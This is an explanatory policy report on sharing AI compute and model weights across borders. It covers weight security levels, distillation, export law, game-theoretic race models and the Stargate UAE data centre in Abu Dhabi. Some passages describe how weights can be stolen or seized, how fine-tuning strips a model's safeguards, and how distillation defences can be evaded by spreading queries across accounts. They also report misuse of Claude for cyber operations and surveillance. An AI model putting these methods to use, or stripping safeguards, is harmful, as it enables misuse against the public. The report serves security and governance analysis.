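# Sharing AI Compute and Model Weights Across Borders: Effects on Disclosure, Security and Misuse

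## What is shared, and who gains control of it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is shared across borders when a developer or government in one country lets a party in another use its models or the chips that train and run them. American companies are helping to build a large data centre in Abu Dhabi, Chinese developers rent chips outside China, British government testers examine American models before release, and European countries pool public supercomputers. Researchers have also proposed laboratories that several states would own together. What the foreign party receives varies widely. A partner with a full copy of a model can keep it permanently, while someone who only sends it questions over a connection loses access when that connection closes.

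### Weights and compute

An AI model consists of a design, called the architecture, and a very long list of numbers, called the weights. Developers set the weights by training the model. They feed it text or other data, measure its errors, adjust the weights slightly to reduce them, and repeat this many times on thousands of specialised chips. Compute means those chips, their power supply and the data centres that house them. To run a finished model, a computer uses the weights to calculate an answer to a user's question. Developers can also change how a finished model behaves by training it a little further, which is called fine-tuning.

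Training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words. These figures are old, but the gap between them shows why the weights matter so much, since whoever obtains them avoids the cost of training. According to RAND, the holder then needs only some chips and the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights.

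Chips are easier to control than model weights because they sit in a building and their owner can switch them off. Someone can copy a file of weights without moving the original.

### Five forms of sharing

Remote access gives the partner the least control. The partner sends questions to a model or runs work on someone else's chips over a network, and never holds the weights or the hardware. The provider can end access by closing the account. Both the provider and the cloud company whose machines carry the traffic can log what users ask. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals to have cloud companies keep records and enforce AI rules, and notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on privacy more than monitoring a training run does. The state where the servers are located and the provider's home state can both compel the service to follow their orders. The user's own government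 has power over the user but has no servers within its reach to seize.

A developer that trains a model on rented chips in another country stores its weights on the chip owner's machines during training, and can then download the finished model. After that, the owner can refuse further jobs but cannot take the model back.

With hosted weights, a developer places a full copy in a data centre under another jurisdiction and tries to control it remotely. Stargate UAE, the American-Emirati data centre in Abu Dhabi, raises this problem. The developer can delete the copy or withhold the decryption key, as long as the machines still respond to its commands, but the host has the building, the power supply and the chips. Confidential computing limits what the host can inspect. The weights stay encrypted until they reach a sealed area of the chip, and the chip proves which software it is running before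 the developer releases the key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, see promise in preventing weights from leaving a data centre and then closely monitoring the centre, but warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

Ansari, who is more pessimistic, assessed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting how models run, and rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state that operates the model itself. The host state can legally compel the site's operator, while the developer's state can compel the developer, and their orders may conflict. The host state can also send police into the site.

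Joint training is harder to place on the scale, because control depends on where the finished weights end up. If they stay in one partner's data centre, that partner has most of the control a host would have. If every partner takes a copy home, the project becomes a weight transfer. Some technical designs divide the weights so that no partner holds the whole model. Any partner can withdraw its chips or staff midway, but the others keep what they have learned. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that know-how, unlike weights, does not sit in a single digital file, and that some of it can pass in a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Each partner can inspect the work on its own machines, and each state can compel cooperation from the sites and people within its borders.

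Transferring the weights gives the partner a full, usable copy of the model. A contract may require the partner to return it, but the developer cannot reliably check that no duplicate remains. After the transfer, only the partner sees how it uses the model, and the partner's government can demand the copy under its own law. Google DeepMind (2025), in recommending tighter security, observed that access to weights "allows removal of most safeguards". The holder usually removes them by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it complies with requests it used to refuse. Ansari points out that restrictions outside the model can still apply after this. For example, a cloud company may screen its customers, but that helps only when the holder runs the model on the company's machines.

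Anyone can obtain open weights, and the developer cannot withdraw them or inspect all their uses. Governments have no single host to compel, so each can reach only the copies and users on its own territory. RAND excludes open-weight models from its study because guarding one copy achieves nothing once the public has others. A leak can also make weights available to everyone, without the developer's consent. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

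### Disclosure, protection and misuse

Whether a transfer of control is harmless or dangerous depends mainly on its effects on disclosure, security and misuse. Disclosure means telling others about a model's capabilities, weaknesses or incidents. These others may be a partner, a government or the public, and one may learn more under an arrangement while another learns less. For example, a developer might show a partner government alarming test results that both then keep secret. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, publishes its unusually open Frontier Safety Roadmap with redactions and gives the full text to its full-time employees, its board and the trust that oversees the company.

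Protection concerns the weights, which outsiders may steal, insiders may carry out, or a host state may seize. Sharing tends to give more people access, and the experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were already a significant risk. Existing security plans address seizure least well. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state that steals in secret, though its list of threats includes armed break-in and military takeover. It also warns that developers will have a "significantly harder time" in countries whose intelligence services use state power against targets on their own soil.

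Users, partners or governments can misuse a model without having its weights. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* describes suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals who used Claude in cyber operations. In the same disclosures, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic said that state-aligned actors and commercial spyware vendors had built surveillance systems with Claude.

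Partners can weaken safeguards without meaning to. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they had been vetted by outside vendors rather than by Anthropic. The case shows how a safeguard can depend on a partner's hiring checks, though it is evidence of exposure rather than harm.

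### How well developers protect the weights

RAND grades the protection of model weights by which attackers a system can likely stop. It interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, compiled 38 ways to get at weights, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. The resulting scale has five security levels (SL), each of which includes the measures of the levels below it.

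| Level | What it should stop | Example of an attacker | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | A hobbyist who tries known tricks on random targets | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Moderate-effort professional attacks | A skilled individual hacker looking for an easy target | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | A disgruntled employee | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
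| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | An intelligence agency on one of its routine operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A major power that makes this theft one of its few priorities | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. RAND also warned that strong protection around one copy of the weights is of little use if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. Weights that a developer guards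 well at home are therefore only as secure as the foreign site that holds a duplicate.

Developers' statements from 2026 are hard to place on RAND's scale. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to using it. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April version sets a "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, which means RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. This is close to SL3, but setting the standard does not show that Google DeepMind meets it.

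The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to maintaining its own ASL-3 safeguards. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" only for the industry as a whole, once models can replace scarce weapons experts or automate the work of top research teams. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, attributes this to the company's argument that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. Anthropic says in its roadmap that it hopes to keep its weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts", but it doesn't name a RAND level. In May the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of isolated environments and added goals for physical security as its own data centres grow.

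In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, at its Critical level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards even during development. The company listed its precautions as isolated testing, restricted network access, and stronger weight protection and encryption.

An undated newsletter, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, places the leading companies broadly at SL3, which means they are not secure against states. This is one outside estimate, and outsiders cannot check much of what it is based on. If it is about right, current protection does not reliably stop the attackers who matter most in arrangements between governments.

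Anthropic's policy contains a possible way around part of this problem. Anthropic would calibrate its security to the strongest attackers outside a credible, industry-wide safety regime, so members would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. Allied projects could then need considerably less security. But this depends on the regime binding its members, and it does not protect against an outsider who breaks in through the member with the weakest security.

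### Distillation

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to imitate them. The rival still needs chips and a model to train, and it does not get an exact copy. It also chooses which safeguards, if any, to include in the new model.

RAND lists distillation as an independent threat to weights, one that good security elsewhere does not prevent. Most of its experts agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks like this one was very uncertain. Defences have to work at the point of use, for example by limiting how many questions one account can ask. A determined user can spread the questions over many accounts, which Ansari lists among the threats to systems that monitor model use. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, concern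 about hacking abilities shaped the company's distillation defences as well as its weight security. Giving a partner generous remote access therefore carries a risk, even though it ranks lowest on the scale of control. A host that can read the traffic to a model might collect the same answers without asking any questions.

### When access counts as an export

An export licence is a government's permission to send controlled goods, software or technology abroad, but under American law a company can need one even when nothing leaves the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency of the US Commerce Department, treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. According to BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, the company needs a licence if sending the same technology to that country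 would require one and no exception applies. The rule does not cover US citizens, permanent residents or protected persons such as refugees. For everyone else, BIS generally goes by the most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so it treats a release to an Indian national with permanent residence in Britain as an export to Britain. BIS's *Deemed exports* calls the transfer of controlled American technology to a third-country national overseas a "deemed re-export". Published technology generally needs no licence. The FAQs date from before 2013 and do not cover model weights, but the principle that access alone can count as an export is useful background to the June 2026 order on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

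## What models of technology races predict about sharing

Game theorists have modelled races in which a competitor can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. Sharing compute or weights can give a partner a stake in its rival's success, and so less reason to race. But a partner that receives chips, know-how or weights also becomes a closer competitor, which can intensify the race. The models reduce companies and states to a few numbers, so they are better at showing whether a factor encourages or discourages racing than how strongly it does so.

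### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models a race to build the first very powerful AI, and several later models build on it. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

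A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds receives 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that one leads by D. Capability and safety have the same units here, so a lead of 0.2 allows the leader to take 0.2 more precautions than its rival and still draw level. To overtake a leader with safety s, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below s − D. It then wins, and its expected payoff is about s − D. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as

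(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, or equivalently s ≤ D/e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety, s, to D/e, but beyond that point the laggard would gain by overtaking. Since s cannot exceed 1, the leader's safety is the smaller of 1 and D/e, the result Armstrong and colleagues give.

| Situation | Lead D | Enmity e | Leader's safety s | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
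| A shared stake halves enmity | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| The stake halves enmity, but sharing also halves the lead | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Sharing halves the lead and leaves enmity unchanged | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 87.5% |

A joint arrangement can thus reduce enmity, which weakens the motive to cut corners, but it can also shrink the leader's lead, which adds pressure to cut them. It makes the race safer only if enmity falls by a larger proportion than the lead. The exception is a leader whose lead (D) is greater than the enmity (e). It already takes every precaution, so it can give away some of its lead without reducing safety.

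Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, and merging into joint projects. Sharing technology might also narrow the leader's lead, which their formula implies could cancel the benefit of lower enmity, but they do not discuss this. Sharing a copy of the weights narrows the lead more than giving remote access does, even if the recipient uses that access to distill the model.

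Merging avoids some of this problem because it removes a competitor instead of strengthening one. In the model, fewer teams usually means less danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. In that paper's model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and they put more of a fixed pool of resources into speed when the industry is more fragmented. Neither result covers a partnership whose members keep competing.

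### Revealing capabilities to rivals

Armstrong and colleagues compare three states of knowledge. Teams may know nobody's capability, including their own. They may know only their own, which is private information, or everyone's, which is public information. The paper's abstract states that danger increases with information, but its formulas give a more mixed picture. They assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, ability counts for more than risk-taking. For two teams with an enmity of 0.8, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

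| Maximum capability µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 63% | 59% |
| 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, but developers that test their own models can hardly remain ignorant. They can decide whether to let a rival see the results, and whether private or public information is safer differs between the rows. With private information, weak teams take the risks, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak. With public information, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind. As µ rises, the chance of two weak teams falls faster than the chance of two evenly matched ones, so public information becomes more dangerous than private information. The paper adds that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach.

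In this model, the state with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. A number m, called decisiveness, determines how much a lead improves the odds of winning. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 55 percent of the time when m is 1, 77 percent when m is 6 and 88 percent when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches the smaller of 1 and D/e, as before.

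Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is less risky than private information except when decisiveness is high. In their plotted example, with an enmity of 0.9, the order reverses at m = 6. When luck matters more, two evenly matched states gain less by cutting corners, and both quickly become more careful if each can see that they are matched. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly. The finding contradicts the general warning in the abstract of *Racing to the Precipice*, but not the exceptions in its body.

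The model is hard to apply to AI because nobody has measured m for it. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low in a new field and to rise as the remaining steps become clearer, and they give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 the American government could accurately forecast how long the remaining work would take. If AI follows the same pattern, disclosure to a rival could be helpful early on and harmful near the end.

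Emery-Xu and colleagues also use Cold War cases to illustrate the effect of the gap between rivals. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that it was narrowly behind and set off a race. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme hidden and did not provoke a race. In the missile race, Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and American planners who believed they were far behind began a rapid build-up. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented the build-up. However, better information did not end it. By 1961 the United States knew it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, yet it had more than 1,000 by 1965, although missile numbers are only a rough guide to risk-taking.

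Even a large lead may not always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safer. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it finds that a larger gap between leader and laggard lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A very hostile laggard may gamble because it has little to lose. Narrowing the gap could then reduce the danger, the opposite of what D/e predicts.

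### Watching rivals over time

In the models so far, competitors learn each other's capabilities once and then choose. Real rivals can watch each other and respond, so disclosure can also help them enforce restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, which is below the firms' maximum speed of 1. The risk of a disaster begins when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. Both firms can avoid the risk by keeping to speed g, but each may be tempted to pull ahead.

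The temptation to race grows if internal models stay hidden for a period L before deployment. A firm that races in secret builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react. If safety research advances at half of full speed (g = 1/2), a year of concealment gives the firm a lead of half a year of development. The firms race even if concealment is brief when disaster is unlikely enough, but joint restraint is possible however long concealment lasts when disaster is likely enough. Between these extremes, restraint can last only if concealment is brief. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an outside evaluator embedded in the company.

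This is consistent with the finding that knowledge of a close rival can be dangerous. Learning that a rival is close may lead a firm to speed up, but expecting the rival to notice may deter it. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the firms have a pattern of restraint to protect. Sharing a single alarming test result with a competitor, without agreeing on what either firm will do next, resembles the one-off race more than the repeated one.

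Monitoring also needs some trust in the party being monitored. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume that a firm which stops development cannot restart. If its rival learns of the stop too slowly, there are outcomes in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. But at intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, which eliminates an outcome in which both would have stopped early. Still faster detection restores that outcome, so a modest improvement in transparency could make matters worse before a larger one helps.

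### Shared stakes

The proposals for a US-led training partnership and for an international project modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat both assume that parties behave better when they share the gains. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formal reason for this. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy a technology, and the first to deploy gains an advantage. A catastrophe would harm both players, whichever caused it, so the expected loss is the same for the leader and the follower and cancels out when a player compares the two positions.

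The result is what Tan calls a "suicide region", in which rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A worse catastrophe enlarges the region because it makes deployment less attractive overall without giving either player more reason to let the other go first. Tan finds that sharing the prize and imposing private liability can together eliminate the region. Sharing the prize reduces the need to be first, and liability makes unsafe deployment more expensive for the player responsible.

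The formula D/e suggests how much the winner would have to share. In the earlier example, e was 0.8, so a successful winner had 1 and the loser had 0.2. If the winner hands over 0.25, it keeps 0.75 and the loser has 0.45, or 60 percent as much, which is equivalent to an enmity of 0.4. Halving enmity would therefore require the winner to give up a quarter of its gain. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also bases a model of sharing AI profits on the public-information case of Armstrong and colleagues.

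States compete for more than money. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish between enmity from an existing rivalry and enmity from the power a technology would give the winner. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain rather than Germany. Allies who share revenue may therefore reduce enmity that was already low, while the state they fear most remains outside the arrangement.

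In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to calculate how much competition for a commercial prize affects the speed and danger of AI development. In the model, three AI companies choose how much of their compute to spend on making models more capable. Faster research improves a company's odds of winning the prize but increases the risk of a catastrophe for all three, and each company takes account of only a third of the risk it adds. In the main example, the most dangerous period of development lasts 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If speed no longer affects who wins the prize, the period lasts 55 months and the chance falls to 12 percent. Under a common limit chosen for the companies' joint benefit, the period lasts 69 months and the chance is 6 percent.

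Gan removes the contest by awarding the prize by lottery. Splitting the prize equally would have the same effect on companies that care only about their expected gain. Pooling only half the prize would halve the reward for speed, and Gan's figures imply that this would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent.

These percentages illustrate a scenario and do not estimate real risks. Gan takes the 75 percent and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and sets how much the contest matters so that the companies race at the assumed speed. The contest's large role partly results from this choice. Removing the contest accounts for about 91 percent of the difference between racing and the common limit if Gan removes it first, but only 39 percent if he first makes each company count all the risk it adds.

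Gan also concludes that if every company immediately publishes every capability finding, all of them slow to the pace of the common limit. This seems to conflict with the older model in *Racing to the Precipice*, where sharing that reduces the lead to zero leads to no precautions at all. The results differ because Armstrong's teams are level but can still win by cutting corners, whereas Gan's companies share each new advance and can never get ahead.

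Partial sharing can therefore be more dangerous than either secrecy or complete openness, because it may let competitors catch up without stopping them from pulling ahead again. Gan acknowledges that real releases come with delays, that companies keep some research private, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model omits. Most cross-border arrangements involve much less sharing than the ideal case requires, so the reassuring result for that case does not apply to them.

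*The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, models a bargain in which the leader shares technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The deal can be self-enforcing because each side loses by leaving it. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only for some sizes of gap between leader and laggard.

Shared stakes also need a way to bind the participants. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) extends Tan's model with a voluntary scheme that finances itself from the surplus of the race and speeds up safety research. Gan's results give reason to doubt that a purely voluntary scheme would last, because each company in his model gains by breaking a pledge to slow down, even though all do better if everyone keeps it.

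### Where the assumptions fail

Models that treat safety as a single number leave out conflicts between precautions. For example, giving more outside testers access to a model's weights may uncover a dangerous flaw, but it also makes the weights easier to steal. Companies may also respond to safety improvements by moving faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if companies kept the same speed, but only to 66 percent once they race harder in response. Sharing safety research would still help, but by less than if companies did not speed up.

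If only one competitor can win, the loser's recklessness does no harm. In the first worked example, the laggard's safety is only 0.05, but its AI never runs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants played competing companies for at least five rounds and could develop their technology safely or unsafely. Those who fell behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, which suggests that people do behave like the laggard in the example.

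In practice, the loser of a race may deploy its own model soon after the winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine a version of the race in which both states affect the chance of disaster, and find that it is more dangerous because each state receives less of the benefit of its own precautions and so takes fewer. This version describes weight transfers better than the original, because a partner that receives a full copy of a model has the same power to cause a disaster as the developer.

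Theft can remove the lead altogether. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) warns that stolen models could let rivals catch up quickly at little cost, and notes that even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union. In the exercises described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in all the games. These results reflect players' expectations and don't measure how often theft succeeds.

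A simple extension of the formula adds the risk of theft. Suppose the shared stake that raised s from 0.25 to 0.5 also gives the rival extra access, which creates a 50 percent chance that it steals everything before the teams choose their precautions. If the theft happens, D and s both fall to 0. Average safety across the two outcomes is therefore 0.25, the same as without the shared stake.

None of these race models includes misuse by a partner, because they count any AI model that works as a success. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists harmful acts by a partner among the risks of cooperation, along with exposing secrets and advancing a rival's capabilities. Suppose misuse ruins one in five otherwise successful outcomes, whoever wins. If s is 0.5, the chance of a good result drops from 0.5 to 0.4. The teams still choose the same s, because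 misuse reduces the value of winning and of conceding in the same proportion. A shared fear of misuse therefore does not slow this race, for much the same reason that a shared fear of catastrophe does not slow the race in Tan's model.

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that rivals disclose honestly. With a true lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the laggard has an expected payoff of only 0.05. If it convinces the leader that the gap is 0.4, the leader raises its safety level to 0.5. The laggard can then win with a safety level just below 0.3, which makes its expected payoff about six times as high. A leader that understands this will distrust reassuring reports from a rival unless someone can check them. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave both voluntary disclosure and spying to later work, although they note that spying probably advanced the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two.

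## The American-Emirati data centre in Abu Dhabi

Stargate UAE is a large AI data centre under construction near Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate it. The data centre would take up 1 gigawatt of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. The project combines two effects from the race models. It gives the UAE a stake in the success of American AI companies, and it also gives the UAE chips that it might one day use to compete with them.

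### From Microsoft's investment to chips without licences

In April 2024, Microsoft and G42 announced a $1.5 billion partnership, along with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the agreement sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. The embassy does not specify the standards or what happens if G42 fails to meet them. Microsoft has kept investing, and Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026) puts its total commitment in the country at $15.2 billion since 2023.

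The two governments announced a wider partnership in May 2025, during a visit by President Donald Trump. G42 would build the campus and several American companies would help to operate it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Silicon UK's *UAE 'Stargate' Data Centre To Begin Operation 2026* describes a preliminary deal that could let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, about 100,000 of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that the UAE agreed in return to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres through Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

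The chips came slowly because the US government still had to approve every sale. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the export of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to G42 and the Saudi company Humain, according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), a critical analysis of the deal in Just Security. That could mean 35,000 each or 35,000 between them, but 35,000 each is more likely given the power figures. The same article says the chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country, and Silicon UK cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that a server with 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts. At that rate, 35,000 chips would draw 68 megawatts, a plausible load for a 100-megawatt site that also has to cool them, while half as many would draw only 34 megawatts.

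G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year. By July 2026 it had received only a first batch, whose size neither government has given.

### What group A:5 changes

BIS sorts countries into groups that determine how easily American exporters can send them controlled goods. On 10 July 2026 it moved the UAE into group A:5, which also contains long-standing American allies in Europe and Asia. BIS's Federal Register text, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), also removes the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4, whose members face restrictions on exports related to chemical and biological weapons and to missiles.

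The move makes more licence exceptions available, which are standing permissions to export without applying for a licence each time. One of them, Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), covers military items, some satellites, and equipment for uses such as oil production and civil nuclear power. In the UAE, it applies only to recipients on an approved list.

BIS currently enforces its licence requirement for AI chips only for certain groups of countries and for companies with parent companies in some of those groups. The move to A:5 would therefore have allowed chip exports to almost anyone in the UAE without a licence. To prevent this, BIS kept a chip licence requirement specifically for the UAE and exempted the recipients below.

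| Recipient | AI chips without a licence | STA | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | Yes | No | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Yes | Yes | Includes their subsidiaries |
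| Other companies in the UAE | No | No | May apply to join the list |

The exemption applies only if the company that takes delivery and every end user are on the list. The licence requirement also covers transfers within the UAE, so G42 would need a licence to pass its chips to an unlisted Emirati company. Other American restrictions on particular uses and users still apply. G42 and Core42 have until 6 April 2027 to become American companies, after which they would have to apply to keep their approval.

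Just Security describes the result as "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42. *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, is more cautious. It contrasts press reports of licence-free hardware with a rule that has conditions and an exception for advanced computing. This reading is right for the country as a whole, but the licence requirement has largely disappeared for Stargate UAE because G42, OpenAI and Oracle are all on the list. TrendForce's estimate implies that the first 200 megawatts need about 100,000 chips, nearly three times what G42 could buy under the November licence, so even the first phase probably needed further approvals.

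### Who controls the site

G42's subsidiary Khazna Data Centers is developing the site, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026), an entry in the research organisation's directory of large data centres, lists OpenAI as the user and G42 as the probable owner of the chips. OpenAI and Oracle are to run the computing cluster, and the American company Cisco supplies network security.

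The split at Stargate UAE appears to leave the hardware with G42, an Emirati company, and daily operation with American companies. A government that wants something from a data centre on its territory normally has to put pressure on the owner, and an independent owner can object or at least warn its customers. G42 lacks that independence because Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls it, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

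The published terms do not specify who can enter the server halls, whether American inspectors may visit without notice, or whether Emirati police would need OpenAI's consent to enter. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, but its July rule gives that officer no specific right to enter the site.

The data centre is subject to both American and Emirati law, just as any data centre that an American company uses abroad is subject to American and local law. American export law also continues to apply to the chips here after they leave the United States. If G42 becomes an American company, the US government will gain more authority over it, but will still have none over the Emirati police.

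### Capacity and the location of the weights

Stargate UAE had no working capacity according to Epoch AI's update of 18 November 2026. Epoch AI projects 200 megawatts by December 2026 and the full gigawatt by January 2028, but its latest high-resolution satellite image, which shows two partly built structures, is a year old, so more recent progress is harder to check. In El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, an executive of a state-owned AI company says work "never stopped" during the war with Iran, and the newspaper describes the first phase as almost finished. In June 2026 Khaleej Times expected that phase to be complete by the third quarter, so the schedule seems to have slipped a little. The UAE Embassy promises 500 megawatts in 2026, well above the 200 megawatts in the companies' own announcement.

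The full campus is much further from completion. It could consume power equal to a quarter of current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

No public source establishes whether the weights of any frontier model are, or will be, at Stargate UAE. The best evidence is a deal made on 2 November 2026 between OpenAI, G42 and the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company (ADNOC). The system covered by the deal will use OpenAI's GPT models with computing infrastructure in the UAE, according to The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*. Entrepreneur Middle East's *ADNOC Makes AI History With OpenAI and G42 Partnership* (2026) says the infrastructure is G42's.

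If the GPT models run on G42's machines, at least one copy of their weights will be in the UAE. But the announcement could also describe a system that keeps ADNOC's data and software in the country and sends questions to models abroad. Neither article says which GPT models ADNOC will use. Judging by Epoch AI's figures, any deployment starting now would probably have to use another Emirati data centre.

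Once Stargate UAE opens, OpenAI will have a strong reason to store weights there. The Commerce Department has promised fast service to the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. Sending every question to servers in the United States would defeat much of that purpose. OpenAI could keep its most capable models in the United States and run weaker ones in Abu Dhabi, but it has not publicly committed to doing so.

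### Published conditions for security and customers

The May 2025 announcement commits the UAE to strict measures against chip diversion. It also reserves the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers, and promises stronger checks on customers' identities. The November licences required "rigorous security and reporting", as Just Security notes, and limited remote access from China. Those limits came through licences, so a recipient that no longer needs a licence no longer has to accept them. The July rule does not replace them with published standards for customer screening, and it does not mention model weights.

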